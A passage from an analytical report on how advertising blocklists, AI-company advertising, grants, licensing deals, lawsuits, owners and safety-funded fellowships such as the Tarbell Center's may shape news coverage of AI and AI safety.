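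A blocked page usually still carries advertisements, but they sell for less. Suppose four advertisers would bid $8, $6, $4 and $3 per thousand views, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. If the top two have blocked the word "attack", they don't bid on an article containing it, even though they haven't read the article, and the publisher earns $4 per thousand views instead of $8.

Jo Allan, who heads Newsworks, the trade body for British newspapers, describes how advertisers' blocklists have grown in *Advertiser blocklists spread during pandemic and have only got worse* (2026). One leading publisher showed Newsworks a list of 34,000 words in 22 languages. During the pandemic, terms such as "coronavirus" spread to hundreds of lists or more, just as readership was booming. Newsworks predicted that British publishers would lose up to £50 million. The lists also block advertisements on a lot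 of sports coverage, including 45% of the publisher Reach's coverage of the Euro 2024 football final, according to Reach.

Publishers gave their own figures to Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing. CNN International had tracked nearly 8,000 blocked keywords on its sites, *Newsweek* regularly saw up to half of its advertising space blocked, and Reach's articles that mentioned "Trump" and "war" earned 20% less. Reach's figure is the most useful for judging an editor's incentives. In the invented example, the investigation attracted an audience worth $9,000. A 20% cut would remove $1,800 and reduce the net gain from $4,000 to $2,200, before counting any revenue lost from offended advertisers. The investigation would still be worth running, but the rewritten announcement would look better by comparison.

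How much blocking happens is disputed. IAS and Reuters tested news pages that IAS's more sophisticated software had cleared as suitable for advertisers. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* reports that 54% of those pages would have triggered a typical keyword list. The test involved no live advertising campaigns, and IAS sells the software that looked better in it. IAS told AdExchanger that keyword lists alone block only 0.25% of the impressions it handles, while the Reuters executive said that advertisers appeared to use long lists in most cases. Both could be right, because IAS's figure covers more than news sites and leaves out blocking by its other tools.

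The more sophisticated tools also flag a lot of news. For *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026), Smith, Grossman and colleagues collected the labels that IAS, DoubleVerify and Oracle had attached to 3,219 articles on 51 popular sites. Of these articles, 44% had been flagged as unsafe by at least one of the three companies. The share was 52% on general news sites and 33% on specialist ones.

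The labels were also erratic. The three companies disagreed about the safety of 42% of the articles that all of them had rated, and IAS labelled an article about an update to Samsung phones as a high drugs risk. However, a label does not by itself keep ads off an article, because each advertiser chooses which categories to avoid. Smith and colleagues counted an article as unsafe under IAS if it had any label at all, so the 44% is an upper limit on the share of articles that a cautious advertiser might avoid.

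### Whether grim news harms the brands beside it

Advertisers block words because they fear readers will associate their brand with the bad news next to it. Stagwell, an advertising group, tested this on 50,000 Americans. According to Fortune's *Advertising in news is good business despite brand safety fearmongering* (2025), brands scored the same on key measures whether their advertisements sat beside stories about shootings and war or beside business, sport and entertainment. Stagwell reported that 65% of the youngest adults intended to buy from brands shown beside articles on the Middle East conflict, compared with 69% for brands beside sport. The one exception The Current mentions is that Republicans thought less of advertisements next to stories about Joe Biden.

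A British version tested advertisements for six brands beside eight kinds of story, and overall the results differed by less than three percentage points, as The Media Leader's *Advertising adjacent to quality news content is brand-safe regardless of topic* reports. These tests measured what people said they intended to buy rather than what they later bought. Stagwell ran the research as part of a campaign to persuade companies to advertise in news.

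Academic experiments have had mixed results. Smith and colleagues cite one that found advertisements were no less effective when they ran before "unsafe" YouTube videos, and two that found harm when advertisements appeared beside offensive or unsafe content. An offensive video is different from a sober report about a war, so these findings don't necessarily contradict Stagwell's. On the whole, the fear of advertising beside serious news seems exaggerated.

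That doesn't help publishers much if advertisers remain afraid. In a recent industry poll that Allan cites, 47% of advertising agencies and 42% of advertisers said they would not relax their settings. But DoubleVerify, one of the rating companies, now restricts keyword blocking to pages it has not yet classified, according to Digiday.

### Are AI stories blocked?

There is no documented case of an advertiser blocking "artificial intelligence", "superintelligence" or any similar term. Newsworks' published list of commonly blocked words contains no AI term, and none of the three rating systems that Smith and colleagues examined had a category for AI. This is weak evidence that such blocking never happens, because advertisers rarely disclose their lists. But blocking "AI" would be a strange choice when so many companies now want to be associated with it.

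The Newsworks list does include words that often appear in stories about AI safety, such as "nuclear", "war", "attack", "crash" and "accident". A report comparing AI risk to nuclear war contains two of them, while a company's launch announcement probably contains none. IAS also has a category for cyber security, which might catch stories about AI systems breaking into computers. Such blocking would make safety stories less profitable than product stories. But the list also includes "stock" and "hit", so it would catch some business stories too, such as an article reporting that a chipmaker's stock had hit a record.

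Specialist coverage may be affected too. IAS flagged 43 of the 93 articles it rated from the technology magazine *Wired*, and Oracle flagged 22 of 92. The study doesn't say how many of those were about AI.

Climate change is probably the closest precedent among long-term risks. An executive at Thomson Reuters said at a Digiday event that, after a run of disasters, advertisers had created new categories to keep their ads away from climate coverage while promoting their own sustainability efforts. He called this almost hypocritical. If advertisers reacted similarly to an AI disaster, the companies avoiding the coverage might well be the ones advertising their AI features.

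An outlet devoted to a blocked subject has no other pages on which to run advertisements. A source in 404 Media's *Advertisers Don't Want Sites Like Jezebel to Exist* linked the closure of Jezebel, an American feminist website, to the provocative topics it covered. A site that reported only on AI catastrophes might face the same problem, whereas a newspaper could make up the lost revenue with advertisements beside its recipes and football coverage.

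### What happens when the advertising goes elsewhere

Newspapers also lose advertising for reasons unrelated to their articles. In October 1968, French state television began to carry brand advertising, giving large companies a new way to reach the whole country. This threatened national newspapers more than local ones, since many local advertisers didn't need a national audience. *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues* (Charles Angelucci and Julia Cagé, 2019) compared the two groups from 1960 to 1974. It used difference-in-differences, as in the recall example of the *Herald* and the *Post*, subtracting the change at local papers from the change at national ones. With invented numbers, if advertising revenue rose from 100 to 104 at national papers and from 100 to 115 at local ones, the estimated effect would be −11, even though both groups grew.

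Angelucci and Cagé found that national papers lost advertising revenue relative to local papers. The national papers also employed fewer journalists, produced less of the news that requires many journalists, and lowered their subscription prices. The study's main weakness is that television advertising arrived a few months after the strikes and protests of May 1968, which may also have affected national papers differently from local ones. But a fall in advertising revenue is a much simpler explanation for cutting staff than a change in political mood.

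The theory behind the study explains why a newspaper might cut reporters it could still afford. A newspaper earns money from each reader through both subscriptions and advertising. Suppose a reader brings in $100 a year from subscriptions and $60 from advertising, and hiring one more reporter for $70,000 a year would attract 500 readers. Those readers would bring in $80,000, which is more than the reporter costs. If advertising revenue per reader fell to $30, they would bring in $65,000, and the publisher would be better off without the reporter.

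Online publishers now face a similar loss because AI features in search engines answer questions that people used to answer by visiting a website. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 report that visits from Google had fallen 7% in a year. At that rate, a site that gets 40% of its visits from Google would lose 2.8% of its visits overall. If it earned $10 million a year from advertising on its pages, it would lose about $280,000, the cost of four reporters at $70,000 each. This can happen even if the AI companies that benefit have no view about how the site covers AI.

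Many newsrooms had few resources to spare. Lee wrote in 2024 that the *Los Angeles Times* and *Sports Illustrated* were each planning hundreds of layoffs, and that the industry had been in crisis for his whole 17-year career, apart from a brief burst of investment between 2013 and 2015. He blames the crisis partly on Google and Facebook, which took much of the advertising that had paid for news.

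Publishers won't necessarily cut all slow reporting first. In the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), publishers planned to do more contextual analysis and explanation (a net score of +82) and less general news (−38). Many expected chatbots to turn general news into a commodity. If they carry out these plans, reporters who can explain an AI safety test may become more valuable, while rewritten press releases may lose their audience to chatbots. But analysing public information is much cheaper than investigating what a company has hidden.

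### Dramatic warnings and sustained reporting

The hunt for clicks and the other two effects predict different AI safety coverage, as the table shows.

| Effect of advertising | Dramatic warnings | Sustained reporting on tests, companies and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the click | More, because they are cheap and draw readers | Less, because the audience rarely covers the cost |
| Keyword blocking | Less profitable if they mention war, attacks or nuclear weapons | Less profitable each time the same words recur |
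| Fewer reporters | Little change, since one reporter can write them quickly | Less, especially where it needs a specialist |

Only 2.8% of AI articles from 2022 to 2024 mentioned existential risk, which suggests that editors were not choosing stories mainly for clicks. If stories about extinction were as popular with readers as the *Guardian* and *Financial Times* anecdotes imply, editors could easily have drawn a lot more traffic by running more of them. They may have doubted the claims about extinction, or run out of new things to say about them.

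The balance between revenue gained from clicks and revenue lost to blocking should also change over time. Suppose an AI disaster triples the audience for safety stories, and advertisers respond by blocking keywords, which cuts revenue per view by 20%. A story then earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times what it used to, so outlets still have reason to publish. But advertisers rarely remove words from their lists, as Allan complains, so once readers lose interest and the audience returns to its old size, a follow-up story would earn only 0.8 times what a safety story earned before the disaster.

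## Payments from technology companies to news publishers

Unlike most advertisers, companies that sell AI have a stake in how newspapers cover it. Technology companies buy advertising from news publishers, give them grants and pay to use their articles, and a few technology executives own newspapers or magazines. Foundations concerned about AI safety pay for some reporting too, presumably hoping for more coverage of the risks. An editor can have less to fear from a company that has signed a five-year contract than from an advertiser spending the same amount, because the advertiser can cancel next week and the company usually can't.

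### Advertising by AI companies

Marketing Brew (2026) published estimates of what five AI developers spent to advertise on linear television (ordinary scheduled channels) in the United States. The estimates came from iSpot, which tracks television advertising.

| Company | 2025 | 1 January to 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
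| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |
| Total | $399.3 million | $266.3 million |

In less than four months of 2026, the five companies spent two-thirds as much as in all of 2025. They may not keep up that pace, because some of them bought Super Bowl advertisements, which cost about $8 million for 30 seconds. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Marketing Brew that the companies were trying to build trust among people whose feelings about AI become more mixed as they learn more about it.

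Advertising spending has also grown outside television. According to Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* (2026), the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that AI brands spent $424 million on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's spending was about 13 times as high, and OpenAI's nine times.

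None of these figures shows how much money reached newsrooms. The money for a Super Bowl advertisement goes to NBCUniversal, which owns NBC News, but it buys time during a football game. Sensor Tower found that OpenAI concentrated its advertising on YouTube and LinkedIn, which belong to Google and Microsoft, so some of the money in the advertising boom went from one technology company to another.

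The New York Times Company earned $142.6 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. In the magazine study by Warner and colleagues, cigarettes supplied an average of 6% of advertising revenue. To reach that share at the *Times*, AI brands would have to spend about $8.6 million a quarter there, or 2% of the $424 million. To reach the 15.1% that mutual funds supplied at *Money*, they would need to spend about $21.5 million, or 5%. They probably don't spend that much with one newspaper, but they could reach either share at a technology site with a small advertising business by spending far less.

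Advertising spending grew too late to explain why earlier coverage was thin. eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity spent $426 million on digital advertising in 2025, more than triple their 2024 total, which was therefore less than $142 million. Few of the articles that Allaham and colleagues counted mentioned existential risk, and all of them date from October 2024 or earlier. When coverage rose sharply in September 2026, the companies were spending far more. Google and Microsoft had advertised other products for years, so editors may already have had reason to be careful with them, but not with OpenAI or Anthropic.

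### Grants from Google and Meta

Google's payments to publishers began with a political dispute. *Google, the media patron* (Fanta and Dachwitz, 2020) describes how European publishers had lost advertising to Google and wanted laws that would make it pay for their content. Google set up a €60 million fund for French publishers in 2013, then paid about €141 million to projects across Europe between 2016 and 2019. It promised another $300 million worldwide for 2019 to 2021.

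The European money mostly went to established companies. About three-quarters went to commercial media and 6% to non-profit media. Recipients used it for projects such as paywalls, automated reporting and new ways of presenting news. *Der Spiegel* received about €1.5 million. Fanta and Dachwitz call it the only major German recipient to fully disclose the sums.

Turvill (2023), in *Google and Meta have made 6,773 grants to news publishers*, reports a wider count by the researcher Charis Papaevangelou, who identified 6,773 recipients of grants or other support between 2017 and early 2022. Of these, 5,510 had received help from Google only, 942 from Meta only and 321 from both. Google said it had distributed $300 million to more than 7,000 news organisations, an average of less than $43,000 each. Most newspapers could survive losing one grant of that size.

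Papaevangelou concluded that the companies mainly wanted "reputational and political gains". Brazil had the second-highest number of recipients, which he suggested was connected to a bill there that might have forced the companies to pay for news. However, a large country with many newspapers would receive many grants anyway. He also had to assemble his list from press releases and reports, which rarely gave amounts.

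Meta's programme had become less active by 2023, but Google's continues. The Google News Initiative's *GNI 2025 Impact Report* describes support for a scheme that pairs journalists in Washington with local outlets to produce political coverage. This comes closer to paying for reporting than a grant for a new paywall does.

### What recipients said about interference

Fanta and Dachwitz interviewed 14 managers and 11 journalists at German media organisations between January and March 2020. Fifteen of the 25 worked for organisations that had received money from Google's European fund. None of the interviewees said Google had tried to influence coverage, and none of the journalists said a publisher or editor had improperly interfered with reporting on Google. Interviewees at organisations without grants had not heard rumours of direct pressure. Two managers and two journalists pointed to articles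 critical of Google that their organisations had published despite taking its money.

Four of the journalists nevertheless thought closer ties could soften criticism. One imagined colleagues deciding not to "go overboard" because Google had paid for such a good project. Another thought a single grant was harmless but worried about repeated grants that jobs might come to depend on. A journalist whose organisation had taken Google's money said nobody had been compromised, but that the only way to be sure was to refuse the money.

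These interviews are fairly good evidence against direct pressure. The researchers promised the interviewees partial anonymity, and they were unlikely to favor Google, since they write for a site that is often critical of technology companies and a trade union's foundation published the study. Fanta had also held a fellowship that Google funded, which prompted the research. But 16 of the 30 managers they approached declined to take part, most often because they didn't want to comment publicly. Interviews are also a poor way to detect self-censorship.

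Grants gave Google clearer influence over publishers' politics. In 2018, while the European Union was negotiating a copyright law that would make platforms pay for news, a Google manager e-mailed a group of publishing managers connected with its fund, warning that the law would harm journalism and suggesting that anyone who felt strongly contact a member of the European Parliament. Google also supported a group of publishers that opposed the law, and almost all the media organisations listed as supporting the group had received money from Google. Those publishers may have opposed the law for their own reasons, but Google still used its relationship with publishers to lobby against the law, which didn't involve changing any articles.

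Later interviews outside Europe deal more with publishers' dependence on Google than with interference in their reporting. *Big tech is painting itself as journalism's savior. We should tread carefully* (Nieman Lab, 2024) draws on interviews with 36 organisations in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East that had won Google grants. Three-quarters had trouble putting the new technology into practice, often for lack of money or expertise, and at least eight projects had closed or never reached the public. The researchers warn that such difficulties can make newsrooms dependent on further funding, but they give no example of Google interfering with a story. Simran Agarwal, who interviewed Indian publishers, also found that Google's support made its already unequal relationship with them more unequal.

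Google also pays for research on journalism. Fanta and Dachwitz note that it has given the Reuters Institute more than £1 million a year since 2015 for its study of how people use digital news. This funding evidently didn't stop the institute from publishing a result unflattering to the technology industry, in its 2018 study showing how often companies' products and announcements prompted British articles about AI.

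### Licensing deals

Licensing deals involve much larger sums than most grants. AI companies pay for permission to train their models on articles, to show summaries of the news in a chatbot's answers, or both. Press Gazette reports that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024. The largest publishers got more:

- OpenAI is reportedly paying News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years.
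- Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years.
- Amazon is paying the New York Times Company between $20 million and $25 million a year.

Most publishers have nothing comparable. The magazine publisher Future described its payment from OpenAI as "not financially material". The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* cites an observer who thinks OpenAI tends to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Brookings, an American research institute, considers individual deals unattainable for the great majority of publishers. The number of deals is uncertain. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) lists more than 40, while another tally has 91.

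Publishers' accounts make it hard to tell how much revenue comes from AI. According to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* (2026), the revenue line that contains AI licensing at USA Today Co. grew by 125.6% in the first quarter of 2026, to $33.75 million, an increase of about $18.8 million in a year. The line also includes other licensing, syndication and commissions on products that readers buy, and the company didn't say how much came from AI. If the whole increase came from AI companies, USA Today Co. would be earning about $75 million a year from them, three times what Amazon pays the *Times*.

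Some deals fund newsrooms directly. OpenAI's three-year agreement with the news site Axios paid for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and gave Axios staff OpenAI's software. A reporter in one of those cities might reasonably think her job depends on OpenAI renewing the agreement.

A fixed-fee contract should protect a publisher better than advertising does while it lasts, because the AI company can't stop paying over one unwelcome article. The company regains its leverage when the contract comes up for renewal, and Digiday's *‘A bitter pill’* says several OpenAI deals soon will. Payment by use, which Amazon agreed with the British publisher Reach, is less secure because the buyer could use fewer articles. Publishers without deals may also want to please AI companies in the hope of getting one, and that could affect more newsrooms than the contracts do.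 Pachal (2026) suggests in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that these publishers may not get deals, because the large agreements seem to be slowing down.

### How much a publisher depends on one deal

The share of revenue that a deal supplies can be compared with the shares in the advertising studies. For the largest deal, the calculation is:

1. $250 million over five years is $50 million a year.
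2. News Corp's annual revenue is roughly $8.5 billion, so OpenAI supplies about 0.6% of it.
3. Adding Meta's maximum of $50 million a year brings the share to about 1.2%.

The figures for the *Times* are similar. Amazon pays it $20 million to $25 million a year, or $5 million to $6.25 million a quarter. The New York Times Company's revenue was $768.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, so Amazon supplied between 0.65% and 0.81% of that.

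But the magazine studies measured shares of advertising revenue, not total revenue. Amazon's payment equals 3.5% to 4.4% of the publisher's advertising revenue of $142.6 million.

| Publication | Source of money | Compared with advertising revenue | Link with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 1997–2002 | Mutual funds | 1.1% | None found |
| *New York Times*, 2026 | Amazon licence | 3.5–4.4% | Not studied |
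| *Wall Street Journal*, 1997–2002 | Mutual funds | 3.8% | None found |
| American magazines, 1959–1986 | Cigarettes | 6% on average | Fewer articles on smoking's risks |
| *Money* | Mutual funds | 15.1% | More favourable mentions |
| *Kiplinger's* | Mutual funds | 28.2% | More favourable mentions |

By this measure, Amazon's payment is about as important to the *Times* as mutual fund advertising once was to the *Wall Street Journal*, where Reuter and Zitzewitz found no effect. But Amazon could end its payment by itself, while the mutual fund money came from many fund families that were unlikely to withdraw together.

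Smaller publishers could be much more dependent on such payments. A publisher with annual revenue of $20 million would get 15% of it from OpenAI if it received $3 million, an amount within the range reportedly on offer.

Shares of revenue may also understate the temptation, because a licence fee is almost all profit. If a publisher normally keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, a fee worth 1% of revenue could supply a tenth of the profit. An editor deciding on one story also weighs the fee against the value of that story, not against the whole company's revenue. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigation of Amazon is worth $100,000 more to the *Times* than it costs. A 0.5% chance of losing a $20 million annual payment would cancel that gain.

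The main incentive against dropping a story to protect such a deal is the risk of losing readers' trust. The *Times* earned $547.5 million from subscriptions in the same quarter. If readers learned that it had dropped a story to protect the Amazon deal, and it lost 1% of its subscription revenue as a result, that would cost about $5.5 million a quarter, as much as Amazon pays. The incentive is weaker for a newspaper with few subscribers because it has less subscription revenue to lose.

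### Newspapers and magazines that technology executives own

An owner can appoint the people who run a newspaper, so he doesn't need to threaten to withdraw money. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the *Washington Post* in 2013 for $250 million of his own money. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Does the Billionaire Model Work?*, written around 2020, also lists Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce as the owner of *Time*, and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, as the owner of the *South China Morning Post*.

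The Hong Kong analysis compared 203 *Post* articles about Amazon with 281 from the *New York Times*, published between 2012 and 2015. Software that looked for words linked to emotions found a similar pattern in both newspapers, which suggests that Bezos's purchase did little to change how the *Post* portrayed Amazon. This evidence is weak because the software was designed for tweets, the database counted updated versions of one *Post* story as separate articles, and counting emotional words can't detect stories that were never written. The *Times* covered Amazon's finances more, but it might have done so whoever owned the *Post*.

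A *Post* employee described a milder kind of influence to the Columbia Journalism Review, saying that he or she tended to think less critically about Amazon than about Facebook, Google or Walmart, out of gratitude for a job that existed because of Bezos. The magazine found no evidence that the *Post* had deliberately favoured Amazon in the postal service story it was examining. For a later article, nobody at the *Post* would go on the record to answer the magazine's specific questions about Bezos's influence. A spokeswoman said the newspaper operated independently, disclosed its ownership where relevant and covered labour and business aggressively.

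Disclosure lets readers judge a published article about Amazon for themselves, but it doesn't reveal articles that never appeared. The *Post* also has financial ties to Amazon's competitors, since it licenses its journalism to OpenAI and takes part in an AI programme for which Google is believed to pay publishers. It therefore has some reason to be gentle with several AI companies, and a comparison of its coverage of Amazon and Google could miss this if it treats both gently.

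### Critical stories and newsroom firewalls

Publishers do print unwelcome stories about companies that pay them. Marketing Brew cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had missed its targets for revenue and new users. The report appeared in 2026, during the five-year deal with News Corp, and was unlikely to please OpenAI, which needed to reassure investors. It rules out a complete ban on criticism, but doesn't show how many other critical stories editors turned down. Financial news is also the *Journal*'s speciality, and a newspaper might be more willing to criticise a company's finances than to cover the dangers of its products.

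Many news organisations try to separate their sales staff from their reporters, an arrangement often called a firewall. Four of the managers Fanta and Dachwitz interviewed said traditional newsrooms had little or no part in the projects Google funded. Larger publishers often gave the work to product or technology departments. At one smaller organisation, however, the journalists who covered Google also ran the Google-funded project.

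A firewall between a publisher's newsroom and its business side works best against direct requests from advertisers or licensing partners. It offers less protection against the influence of what reporters already know. Large licensing deals are public, so an editor can know that OpenAI is paying the company without taking part in the negotiations.

### Publishers that sue AI companies

Many publishers have sued AI companies for using their articles without permission. By May 2026, Press Gazette had counted about a dozen claims against OpenAI, led by the *New York Times*, and about six against Perplexity. Nine American regional newspapers that sued OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2025 are seeking a total of more than $10 billion. That sum is 40 times the reported value of News Corp's five-year deal, though publishers rarely get all they ask for.

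A publisher suing an AI company has the opposite interest from one that takes the company's money, because the suing publisher gains if judges, politicians and the public come to see the company as reckless. Articles about safety failures might contribute to that impression, even though the lawsuits concern copyright. OpenAI's move into advertising adds to the conflict. When OpenAI prepared to test advertisements in ChatGPT, an unnamed publishing executive complained to Digiday that the company would now make money from advertisers by using answers based on publishers' work.

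Some evidence suggests that publishers' own interests can affect their coverage of technology companies. A commentary from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2025), a Canadian think tank, argues that the *Toronto Star* and especially the *National Post* strongly promoted a law that made platforms pay for news, and "vilified" the technology companies. The commentator opposes subsidies for newspapers and is describing opinion pieces as well as news, so this is much weaker evidence than the recall study. But it suggests that technology companies' money could make coverage of them either more favorable or more hostile.

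Publishers often take money from some AI companies while suing others. The *Times* is paid by Amazon and is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. News Corp takes money from OpenAI and Meta and is suing Perplexity. CNN, which has a deal with Meta, sued Perplexity in May 2026 after failing to agree on terms with it. *The Guardian*, *The Atlantic* and Vox Media all signed deals with OpenAI and joined a lawsuit against the Canadian AI company Cohere.

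### Coverage before and after a deal

No study appears to compare a publisher's AI coverage before and after a licensing deal, or the coverage of publishers with and without one. The closest is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), which counted 91 deals but examined chatbot citations rather than news coverage. It found that ChatGPT cited pages from publishers with OpenAI deals 48% more often than pages from other publishers. The deals may not be the cause, since OpenAI tends to sign with large publishers that a chatbot might cite more often anyway.

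The mix of deals and lawsuits could make a good test of whether money influences coverage. Researchers could replace advertising with licensing payments in the recall study's equation and add a term for whether the publisher was suing the company. If money does influence coverage, the *Wall Street Journal* should be less critical of OpenAI, relative to Perplexity, than the *Times*, which is suing both. The *Times* should also cover Amazon less critically than other newspapers do. Because the dates of many deals are public, researchers could check whether coverage changed when a contract began.

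Testing whether these payments affect coverage would be hard, because only a few dozen publishers have large deals, and a publisher that already admires AI may be more willing to sign one. OpenAI also makes far more news than Perplexity, which complicates comparisons between companies. A fair comparison needs events that every newspaper could report from the same facts, as they can with a car recall, but AI companies control much of the information about their own safety failures.

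## Reporters on AI paid for by safety funders

Money from AI companies gives publishers a reason to be less critical of those companies. Some newsrooms now also benefit from money from people who worry about AI, which could have the opposite effect. The clearest example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that trains reporters, pays their salaries and places them at outlets such as *Time*, Bloomberg and NBC News.

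### How Tarbell chooses, pays and places reporters

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in a charity incubator. Its main programme is a one-year fellowship. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, applicants for the 2027–28 class must apply by 22 November 2026, complete a work test and interview with Tarbell before newsrooms interview them. Newsrooms therefore choose fellows from a pool that Tarbell has selected.

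Fellows first take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with graded assignments, and then meet for a week in person. From September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom, and some stay for another year. Tarbell pays them between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on their experience and the local cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' professional experience, get up to $135,000.

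In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that *Time* had taken four fellows and that others had worked at The Verge, the *Los Angeles Times* and The Information. Semafor also had a fellow, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

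Tarbell also supports reporters and newsrooms directly. It offers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single reporting projects and publishes a newsletter, *Transformer*. In October 2026 it announced much larger grants for news organisations. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) puts the total at $10 million or more by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first $480,000 will go to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 to another NPR project. Google's average grant to a publisher is less than a year's pay for one Tarbell fellow.

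### Who funds Tarbell

Tarbell has received about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022, according to Manifund's database of AI safety grants (*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). Coefficient Giving, a foundation known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gave $23.1 million of that, or 89%. It manages the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long paid for work on AI safety, gave another 8%. Most of the rest came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. Members of the movement try to do the most good with limited resources, and they often regard AI as a threat to humanity.

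Tarbell depends on Coefficient Giving far more than any magazine in the advertising studies depended on one industry, so it could hardly afford to return Coefficient Giving's money. It does sometimes turn other money away. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 raised through Manifund because it objected to someone Manifund had hired.

NBC News can easily afford one reporter's salary, and could replace a fellow or do without one. Either would be much harder for a newsletter with two or three writers. *Transformer* probably could not continue at its present size without its main funder, Coefficient Giving.

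### The shortage of specialist reporters

The Tarbell Center estimates that there are only a few dozen full-time AI reporters and says many of them lack time for in-depth investigations. It doesn't explain how it reached the estimate, and it has an interest in a low figure because it raises money to fix the shortage. But if the true number is about 40, a class of 16 fellows adds two-fifths to the world total, so Tarbell's choice of fellows could matter a good deal to the field.

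The Tarbell Center argues on a fundraising page that even technology desks that follow AI closely tend to put model launches and funding deals ahead of slower developments, such as research findings or policy in China. It also says reporters doubt the dangers of AI because few of them have studied the evidence. That may be true of some reporters, but others have read the research and still disagree.

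Subsidies can change which stories a newsroom finds worth doing. If a Tarbell grant covered the $11,000 cost of the hypothetical investigation into skipped safety tests, the outlet's gain, before any loss of advertising, would rise from $4,000 to $15,000, and the investigation would no longer compete with rewritten announcements for money. Paying a fellow's salary does the same for a year of stories, and it also covers the months of learning that newsrooms can rarely afford.

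Some testimony suggests that the training works. After several fellows interviewed him, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote that they had read his papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. But he wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. It is a little awkward for a source to help pay for the reporters who interview him, even if his praise is sincere.

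Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less sure that the field needed more money. In a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces, he wrote that there was more technology reporting every day and that he never ran short of material. Tarbell, however, complains mostly about the depth of stories, not their number.

### Rules on editorial independence

Crosson told Tani that Tarbell keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, said fellows take direction from their newsroom's editors. Coefficient Giving told Tani it plays no part in coverage decisions. According to Creative Writing News, a panel of journalists assesses applications for the smaller reporting grants, and the winners keep control of their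 work.

These promises resemble the usual standard for non-profit newsrooms in the United States. The Institute for Nonprofit News lets its members accept donations for coverage of a particular topic but forbids them to let donors review or influence the articles. AJI, a journalism non-profit, uses the Institute's wording in its own editorial policy. Under this standard, a donor may pay for a reporter on AI or malaria as long as the newsroom decides what that reporter writes.

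The standard protects individual articles but leaves donors free to influence which subjects get a reporter. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, argues that Tarbell exercises editorial power before anything is written, when it chooses whom to fund. Much of the article is invective, but this point is right, because a funder who pays only reporters with a certain interest can influence coverage without telling them what to write.

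How much this matters depends on how narrowly Tarbell chooses subjects and reporters. Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* lists the six subjects that Tarbell wanted in mid-2026: accountability reporting on leading AI companies, AI policy, explainers, government and military use, jobs, and China. None of them requires a reporter to believe in existential risk. Tarbell also says it selects fellows for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not for their ideology. But applicants for a fellowship on AI probably worry about existential risk more than the average reporter does, and Tarbell wants every major newsroom to have a team that understands "societal-scale risks". It is openly trying to influence what the news covers, which agenda-setting researchers call agenda building.

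### The disclosure at NBC News

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Futurism later described the same subpoenas and the experience of Tyler Johnston, who founded one of the groups. The NBC reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and was one of the groups in the story.

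OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. NBC then added a note disclosing the connection. Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing the findings.

The financial link was slight. The institute's $150,000 is about 0.6% of everything Tarbell has received, which would be roughly $400 of a $70,000 stipend. But the donor was a subject of the story, and readers can weigh a connection only if they know about it. The non-profit magazine Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices* sets a sensible rule that a story should disclose any conflict readers could reasonably perceive. Under that rule, NBC should have printed the note from the start, though its absence does not make the story wrong.

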